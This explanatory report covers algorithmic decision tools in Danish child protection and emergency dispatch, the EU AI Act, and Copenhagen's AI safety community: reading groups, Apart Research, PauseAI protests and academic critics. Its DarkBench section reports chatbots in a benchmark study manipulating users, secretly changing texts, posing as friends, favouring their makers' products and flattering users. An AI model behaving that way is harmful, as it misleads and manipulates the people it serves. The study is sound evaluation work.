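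The pattern probably comes from the data. Danish authorities receive more notifications about teenagers and place more of them outside the home, and a small child may be unable to tell anyone about abuse. The model therefore learned what the authorities had noticed and done rather than what had happened to the children. Most removals happen in the teens or shortly after birth, according to *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, a later paper by the lead developer and colleagues (Rosholm, Bodilsen et al., 2024). The model's simple form made the problem worse, because a score that rises steadily with age cannot reflect the peak at birth.

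Two of the auditors also criticise the training data for leaving out children without notifications. In the Crown Princess Mary Center's *CPH Tech Policy Brief #6*, they compare this to teaching an algorithm to find bad apples by showing it only bad ones. This criticism is less convincing than the one about age, because the developers never meant the tool for children without notifications, and many of the notifications they used led to no further action. The auditors' concern about poverty is stronger, because the data include families that get practical help from the municipality but not richer families that pay for the same help.

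The finding on information leakage concerns how the developers measured accuracy. A fair test uses data that played no part in training, but the developers rescaled all their data before setting aside 30 per cent for testing, so information from the test data affected the training data. Hansen and colleagues cite research in which such mistakes greatly inflated a model's results, but they could not measure the effect here. It was probably tiny, because the average of 120,000 records hardly differs from the average of a random 70 per cent of them. The developers also split the data by notification, so the same child could appear in both the training and test data, which could have caused a bigger leak.

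Even the developers' own figure for the model's accuracy was modest. TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Mitigerende foranstaltninger* (2021) gives around 75 per cent on a measure called AUC. This means that, given a child who had one of the three outcomes and a child who did not, the model gives the first child the higher score about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

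Caseworkers nevertheless changed their own assessments in 21 per cent of cases after seeing the scores. One raised the rating of a 16-year-old suspected of a crime from 4 to 8 after the tool showed a 10. In regular use, this influence could make the model look more accurate than it is. If a caseworker intervenes because of a high score, the intervention counts as maltreatment in the data, and the prediction appears to have come true.

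The developers have not published a direct reply to the audit, but their project description from August 2023 addresses several of its points. In the pilot, caseworkers saw the scores only after finishing a case, so the scores had no real influence on decisions about the children. A newer version predicts placement outside the home within 12 months and ranks each child against others in the same age group. This ranking would remove the bias the auditors found between age groups. The developers also gave up testing on real cases.

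Rosholm and colleagues then tested newer models on 173,044 notifications from 2016 and 2017. The best reached an AUC of over 87 per cent, and a check with age-neutral scores led to the same conclusions. In some cases, the authorities did nothing during the four months they have to investigate, but intervened soon afterwards. More than 60 per cent of the children in these cases were in the top fifth for predicted risk, so a model might have drawn attention to them sooner.

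These results come from old records, so they do not show whether a caseworker would have acted on the warning. Caseworkers also decide whether to remove a child, so a model that predicts removals will reproduce any habits behind those decisions. In *Variation in decision-making on out-of-home placements in child and family welfare services*, Villumsen, Poulsen and Rosholm (2025) study how such decisions vary between municipalities and warn that inconsistency can give children unequal access to support.

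Sinatra and Sekara presented the audit to Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office, in August 2025, according to *Roberta Sinatra and Vedran Sekara talk at Rigsrevisionen* (2025), a notice from their research group, NERDS.

### Four models, none in regular use

Ratner and Schrøder studied all four Danish attempts to build algorithms for child protection between 2017 and 2022. They held 39 interviews and gave two of the municipalities pseudonyms.

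| Model | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gladsaxe | Find children at risk before a notification | Halted in 2019, unfinished |
| Decision Support and its successor | Score risk after a notification | Tests on invented cases only |
| Municipality X | Pick out urgent notifications among emails | Kept running in the background |
| Municipality Y | Find notifications in a mailbox | Ended in 2022 |

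In 2021 a legal scholar objected to the successor to Decision Support because its algorithm always collects the same information, whereas caseworkers must consider in each case which information they need. The state's legal adviser confirmed in March 2022 that tests on real cases were lawful, but the researchers dropped them because they thought the legal basis was too weak and expected more public criticism.

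Municipality X receives about 7,000 notifications a year and wanted help finding the urgent ones. After the dispute over Decision Support, it showed caseworkers the model's ratings only at weekly meetings, after they had set their priorities. It evaluated the model and found low accuracy and little trust among the staff. In Municipality Y, caseworkers treated the program as a search function, and it began to mark emails wrongly. The program also ran on Microsoft's cloud, which became a legal problem after an EU court ruled on data transfers to the United States. When a new manager asked what the program cost, the municipality decided that DKK 40,000 a year was too much for a tool that made no difference.

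Ratner and Schrøder conclude that each public controversy narrowed what developers considered acceptable, so later models had less and less influence on decisions. That explains how the two municipalities designed their tools, but the results were disappointing because the tools did not work well enough to save anyone time.

Predictive algorithms are better established in checking welfare payments. Udbetaling Danmark, the national benefits agency, uses them to select recipients for fraud checks. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) criticised the agency for mass surveillance and warned that its models could discriminate against people with disabilities, low incomes or a foreign background. Amnesty also argued that the system probably amounts to social scoring, which EU law bans. The agency replied that it has a legal basis for combining data and rejected the comparison with social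 scoring.

### Corti and the emergency calls

The best evidence on what happens when staff get a live prediction comes from Copenhagen's emergency line. The local company Corti supplied software that analysed calls for signs of cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. The patient's chances depend on someone starting chest compressions at once, so the dispatcher has to recognise the arrest and tell the caller how to do them. One model transcribed the call, and another updated the estimated probability of cardiac arrest every second, based on the words so far.

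*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of the software that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the software flagged a possible cardiac arrest, the researchers randomly assigned the call to either show the dispatcher an alert or not. They randomised 5,242 calls and then excluded 4,588, mostly because the alarm was false, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

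| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the software by itself detected 85.0 per cent of cardiac arrests across all the calls it processed, against 77.5 per cent for the dispatchers. In the group that saw the alerts, it was also about 20 seconds faster.

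The trial's design partly explains this result. Blomberg and colleagues planned for an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5 per cent of the arrests in the trial, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. The trial could include only arrests that the software had detected, and these were evidently easier for people to recognise too. With 654 cases, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven, which rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

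The dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts. Cardiac arrest accounted for fewer than one in 100 calls, so even a low error rate produced many false alarms. Only 17.8 per cent of the software's alarms were correct, compared with 55.8 per cent of the dispatchers' own suspicions. Obeying every alert would have caught 54 more arrests in the two groups together, but it would have required 1,519 extra ambulances, or 28 for each additional arrest. That might be worthwhile, since the total number of ambulances sent out would have risen by only 2.7 per cent, but a dispatcher has to judge each call individually, and any given alert was probably wrong.

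The software also gave no explanation for its predictions, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses it as an example of a medical tool that lacks this feature. A dispatcher who disagreed with an alert could not check which words had triggered it. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have trained the dispatchers better. During the trial, the software missed a quarter of all calls because its servers were undersized.

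### Products and legal duties

Corti has since expanded from emergency calls to software that transcribes consultations, drafts medical notes and suggests codes for records and billing. In 2023 it raised $60 million in a funding round led by Prosus Ventures and Atomico. Using a draft note requires less of a doctor than responding to an alarm, because the doctor can read the note and correct it. The newer products still need their own tests, since the trial did not measure the accuracy of the notes.

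Teton, one of the companies in Gefion's first round of pilots, is closer to the alarm model. It sells hospitals and care homes a system that uses cameras to follow patients' movements and warns staff when, for example, a patient may be about to fall. The emergency-call trial suggests that such a product should be judged by whether wards with it have fewer injuries than similar wards without it, not just by its detection rate.

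The EU's AI Act classes software that evaluates emergency calls as high-risk, along with systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. A tool that ranked children for help would probably fall into the second group. The developers of Decision Support argue that it is not artificial intelligence, because it does not update itself. The Act's definition does not require a system to update itself, so this argument would not be enough to exempt it. Software that performs only a narrow clerical task can fall outside the high-risk class unless it profiles individuals.

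Under the EU AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must control the quality of their training data, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must assess the effect on people's rights before they start using such a system. People must also be told when one helps to make a decision about them, but the parents in the Decision Support pilot were not told. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The Act's bans, including the one on social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

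## AI safety groups and PauseAI protests

People in Copenhagen who worry about existential risk from AI have organised mainly as volunteers, outside the institutions that run the Pioneer Centre and CAISA. They have a reading group, a readers' club for a blog, a protest group and a series of small conferences. Søren Elverlin, whose name recurs most often, hosts the reading group and is the contact for the conferences.

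### Reading groups and meetups

Elverlin's weekly AISafety.com reading group meets online, so its members need not live in Denmark. It was running by early 2017, when it discussed a paper by Kaj Sotala on how feasible the rapid development of superintelligence is. According to the group's listing, *AISafety.com Reading Group*, meetings start with small talk and introductions, then the host summarises a paper for about 20 minutes, and the members discuss it and choose the next one. The summaries go on YouTube. The listing gives Skype, which Microsoft closed in 2025, as the way for newcomers to join, so it is weak evidence that the group still meets every week.

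Some of the same people came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Its national association, Effective Altruism Denmark, is linked to AI safety mostly through individuals. Esben Kran, who founded the research organisation Apart, has sat on the association's board. The movement also has other causes, and Danes in it run projects on snakebite antivenom and on the screwworm, a parasitic fly.

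A third group centres on Astral Codex Ten (ACX), a blog by the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander, and LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. The Copenhagen meetups are casual evenings with soft drinks and a vegan dinner. The group keeps a symbolic "AI Box" to contain discussion of AI, and in the comments on *AstralCodexTen LessWrong Meetup* the host admits to usually ending up in it. The documentary maker Christoffer Dreyer asked to film the first hour of that meetup.

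There is no documented reading group at UCPH, DTU or ITU on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, but a student group could easily exist without a public web page. The Machine Ecology Lab at the University of Southern Denmark, whose main campus is in Odense, on the island of Funen, runs a group called *AI Safety Readings*, which advertises meetings at 14:00 "Copenhagen time". Its sessions listed for February 2026 include one on *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. People of any background may join.

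### Apart Research and its weekend sprints

Kran founded Apart Research in 2022. According to Apart Research's biography of him, he had studied cognitive science, set up a brain-imaging lab at Aarhus University and gone to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on brain-computer interfaces. He reconsidered how soon general AI might arrive because of AI safety researchers he met there and because he discovered that GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, was writing more than 15 per cent of his code.

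Apart Research probably no longer has a base in Copenhagen. In a fundraising appeal from November 2025, it calls itself "remote-first", names no head office and refers to Kran as its previous chief executive. It had about four full-time staff and participants all over the world. It is probably best described as an international organisation with a Danish founder.

Apart lets large numbers of people try research and selects very few to continue. Teams first test an idea and write a short report in a 48-hour weekend sprint. Apart invites promising teams into a "Studio", where they have four to six weeks to turn the report into a proposal. The best proposals lead to fellowships of four to six months, which provide mentoring and computing time and ideally end in a conference paper.

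By November 2025 more than 5,000 people had taken part in Apart's 45 sprints and submitted 485 reports. Apart had also supported 105 fellows, and it counted 22 peer-reviewed publications and 30 placements at other organisations. It estimates that a sprint for 300 people costs about $12,500, or roughly $40 each, and that a fellow costs $5,000. These figures come from an organisation asking for donations, and there is no comparison group. People who give up a weekend to work on AI safety are already keen, so some of the 30 would surely have found such jobs anyway.

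### DarkBench

Apart's most prominent paper, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), grew out of these sprints. It tests chatbots for six dark patterns. Dark patterns are designs that manipulate people into acting against their intentions, such as a website that hides the button for cancelling a subscription. The researchers wrote sample prompts by hand, used language models to generate more and reviewed the results, which left 660 prompts. Each of 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral answered every prompt once, producing 9,240 conversations.

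Three language models then judged whether each conversation contained the pattern. To check the judges, three people labelled 1,680 of the examples. The table's last column gives each judge's agreement with the people as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Pattern | What the chatbot does | Share of conversations | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
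| Sneaking | Changes the meaning of a text it should only rephrase | 79% | 0.42–0.56 |
| User retention | Poses as a friend | 77% | 0.62–0.72 |
| Harmful generation | Produces harmful content on request | 55% | 0.90–0.98 |
| Anthropomorphisation | Presents itself as a person | 35% | 0.64–0.75 |
| Brand bias | Favours its maker's products | 29% | 0.44–0.49 |
| Sycophancy | Bends the truth to agree with the user | 13% | 0.27–0.73 |

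The average was 48 per cent, and rates ranged from 30 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 3 70B. The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke these patterns, so ordinary users would meet them less often. To test for user retention, for instance, a researcher tells the chatbot about a terrible day and asks it to be a friend.

The 48 per cent figure also depends on the judge. Sneaking, the most frequent pattern, is among the patterns on which human and machine judges agreed least. An alternative set of annotations in the appendix lowers Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 30 to 16 per cent and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 61 to 45. All three judging models were also among the tested models or closely related to them, and Google's judge was more lenient than the others about brand bias in Google's models. The differences between developers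 are more reliable than the 48 per cent figure, because models from the same company behaved alike and Anthropic's scored lowest under both sets of annotations.

Kran and colleagues found brand bias in 64 per cent of the relevant conversations with GPT-4 and 1 per cent of those with Mistral 7B. The experiment cannot establish their further claim that some companies explicitly designed their models to favour their own products, because a model may praise its maker as a result of its training data, without anyone at the company having intended it.

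ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, chose the paper for an oral presentation in 2025, which Apart says went to the top 1.8 per cent of accepted papers. The EU's AI Office then invited Kran to help with tests for manipulation. The 14 models tested are now out of date, but other researchers can run the same prompts on newer ones. The paper studies how chatbots behave towards users today, a subject closer to trustworthy AI than to extinction risk.

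### What PauseAI wants

PauseAI has a simpler plan than Apart's, which is to stop. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded the campaign in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, according to Wikipedia's entry *PauseAI*. Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI is improving so fast that companies may soon build systems more capable than people.
2. Nobody knows how to keep such systems under control, and losing control of them could lead to human extinction.
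3. Companies and countries are racing each other, so none of them can afford to stop for long alone.
4. Governments could verify a joint halt, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of chips and only a few firms can make them.
5. Governments should therefore agree on a halt by treaty, until developers can show that their systems are safe.

Most of the dispute is about the second and fourth steps. For the second, PauseAI (2026) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, who said that most experts put the chance of extinction from superintelligence between 10 and 50 per cent. These numbers are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases. But the argument does not depend on their precision, because even a chance of a few per cent would be intolerable in aviation, where far fewer lives are at stake.

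The campaign admits that the fourth step will work only for a limited time. Training gets cheaper every year, and PauseAI (2024) expects that somebody may eventually be able to train a dangerous model on consumer hardware. It therefore suggests considering limits on publishing better training methods and on improving chips. Such limits would be much more intrusive than inspecting a few data centres, and harder to enforce.

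In its 2024 proposal, PauseAI called for a treaty signed by every UN member and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The proposal would forbid training general systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety could be guaranteed. One of its thresholds is 10^25 operations, the same as in the EU's AI Act. Gefion would need more than six months to reach that, so the ban would hardly affect Denmark. But the agency would also have to approve training runs above a certain size, such as those for models with more than one billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, so a Danish group training a fairly ordinary language model would need an international permit. PauseAI (2025) replaced GPT-4 in the headline demand with "the most powerful general AI systems", which makes sense because companies had already trained more powerful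 systems than GPT-4.

PauseAI holds demonstrations to push for a treaty between governments. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue that public pressure makes good regulation more likely and that safety organisations have neglected it.

### Two protests in Copenhagen

PauseAI's international protest on 21 October 2023, shortly before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, included Copenhagen. PauseAI's press release announced protests in eight countries, while organisers writing the day before counted seven locations in six countries. The organisers asked politicians to prevent companies from building superintelligence, and asked companies to say publicly that they would support a pause.

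The second Copenhagen protest accompanied the Paris AI summit of February 2025. PauseAI's *Next International Protest* lists 18 cities, three of them in Norway, and criticises the summit's agenda for leaving very little time for safety. The Copenhagen organiser promised a printed sign for everyone who signed up, hot drinks if possible, and dinner at a nearby restaurant, paid for by PauseAI Danmark. No attendance figure exists for either protest, but the offer of dinner for everyone suggests that the organiser expected a small group. Since the organiser called this the second protest in the city, there was evidently no Copenhagen protest during PauseAI's international protests of May and November 2024.

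No later protest in Copenhagen is documented, though a small one could have gone unnoticed. The movement grew elsewhere. In London, PauseAI and its allies marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta on 28 February 2026. Turnout was more than 300 according to that day's press release, and around 500 according to a later PauseAI summary. The campaign called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI.

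It did not hold the record for long. Anadolu's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* describes hundreds of people marching from the BBC to Downing Street in November 2026. Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) puts attendance at PauseAI's rally on 21 November at about 1,000. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) reports that the German branch drew about 90 people to the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November.

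Stockholm is the best comparison, as a Nordic capital that was on the same list as Copenhagen in 2025. Several hundred people demonstrated there on 5 December 2026, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026). Algorithms can anger Danes too, and Gladsaxe's plan to predict which children were at risk became a national controversy. But that plan concerned their own families' records, and a treaty on superintelligence is more distant.

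### From the street to the conference room

After the second protest, the community's documented events moved indoors, to a company's premises in Brøndby, a suburb west of Copenhagen. The ACX group combined its autumn meetup with a conference on existential risk on 25 October 2025. The programme in *Copenhagen ACX-Risk from AI* included a half-hour presentation of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares whose title summarises its thesis. The meeting did take place, since one visitor commented that they could not find the building and later that they had found it.

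The group announced a second conference for 28 February 2026, the day of the London march. The notice lists dinner but no speakers. On 1 March the group posted *Copenhagen ACX Risk from AI Conference* (2026), an invitation to another similar meeting.

The announcement *Danish AI Safety Conference* describes the August 2026 event as the first national conference on catastrophic and existential risks from AI, following three smaller gatherings. Admission was free, with room for 60 people. Rasmus Herlo, an assistant professor at UCPH, was to give the keynote. Lukas Galke Poech, the contact for the reading group at the University of Southern Denmark, was to talk for 45 minutes on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its answers. The plan also included an afternoon session on governance and five-minute talks by anyone who signed up on the day.

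These are the announced speakers, and no report of the day is available to show whether they spoke or how many people attended. In June the sign-up page of the Danish AI Safety Conference showed 17 people going. Even a full room would have held far fewer than the 2,200 people at EurIPS. The organisers were clearly trying to reach people outside their own circle, since the programme included academics and a session on policy.

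### The critics at the University of Copenhagen

UCPH's Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence studies the AI safety movement more sceptically. Anders Søgaard, a professor there, received DKK 66,000 for a Critical AI Safety Workshop, according to the Carlsberg Foundation's *Critical AI Safety Workshop* (2026). The centre scheduled the workshop for 1 and 2 October 2026.

The call for papers, PhilEvents' *CFP*, criticises the movement for the money and political influence it has gained from rich donors and technology companies. It also says the movement's research falls short of ordinary academic standards, because definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary, estimates of the risk differ too much to be meaningful, and researchers often publish on forums without peer review. Its third criticism is that the people at the movement's centre are mostly white, male, Western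 and privileged, which raises the question of whose future they want to protect.

Ninell Oldenburg, a PhD researcher at the centre, has done the most detailed work. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts: a statement of the extinction argument by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms such as surveillance and discrimination. It finds that all three treat the future as settled unless society adopts the remedy they propose, which is a global off-switch for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen and grassroots resistance for DAIR. Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather have regulators watch how systems behave in use and adjust the rules based on what they learn.

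To their credit, Oldenburg and Papyshev apply the same test to DAIR, whose politics are much closer to the workshop's. But one text per camp is limited evidence, and the charge of determinism seems unfair to MIRI. "This will end in disaster unless we stop" is a conditional warning, and a doctor who tells a patient to quit smoking isn't a fatalist. They also acknowledge that they cannot show how such ideas reach policymakers.

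In spring 2026 Oldenburg presented this paper and two others, one on assumptions about intelligence and one on gender, at a seminar announced in the Center for Philosophy of AI's *Dismantling AI Safety*. The paper on intelligence may prove the most important, because if intelligence is a collection of abilities and not one quantity, it is less clear what it would mean for a machine to be more intelligent than people in general.

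Safety advocates have a good answer to that criticism. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Hawthorne and co-authors analyse the case for existential risk as two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Neither premise refers to AGI or a single scale of intelligence. A critic who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false, and the wealth, sex or skin colour of the people who believe it is irrelevant. If some experts put the risk at 1 per cent and others at 50, that is a reason to investigate and take precautions, not to dismiss the risk. Such disagreement does make it harder to decide how much a treaty would be worth, and the critics are right to ask for better evidence on this point.

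The complaint about money applies to some parts of the movement much more than others. Kran has received grants from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and several other large AI safety funders. The protesters have less money, and in 2026 PauseAI's British branch had only enough to last until the end of June, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *One year of PauseAI UK*. Elverlin has complained that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, left PauseAI and MIRI off a list of work it wanted to fund.

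The London march also suggests that people can campaign against AI's future and present dangers together. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, which campaigns against the harm AI products do now, and the speakers included people AI systems had already affected.
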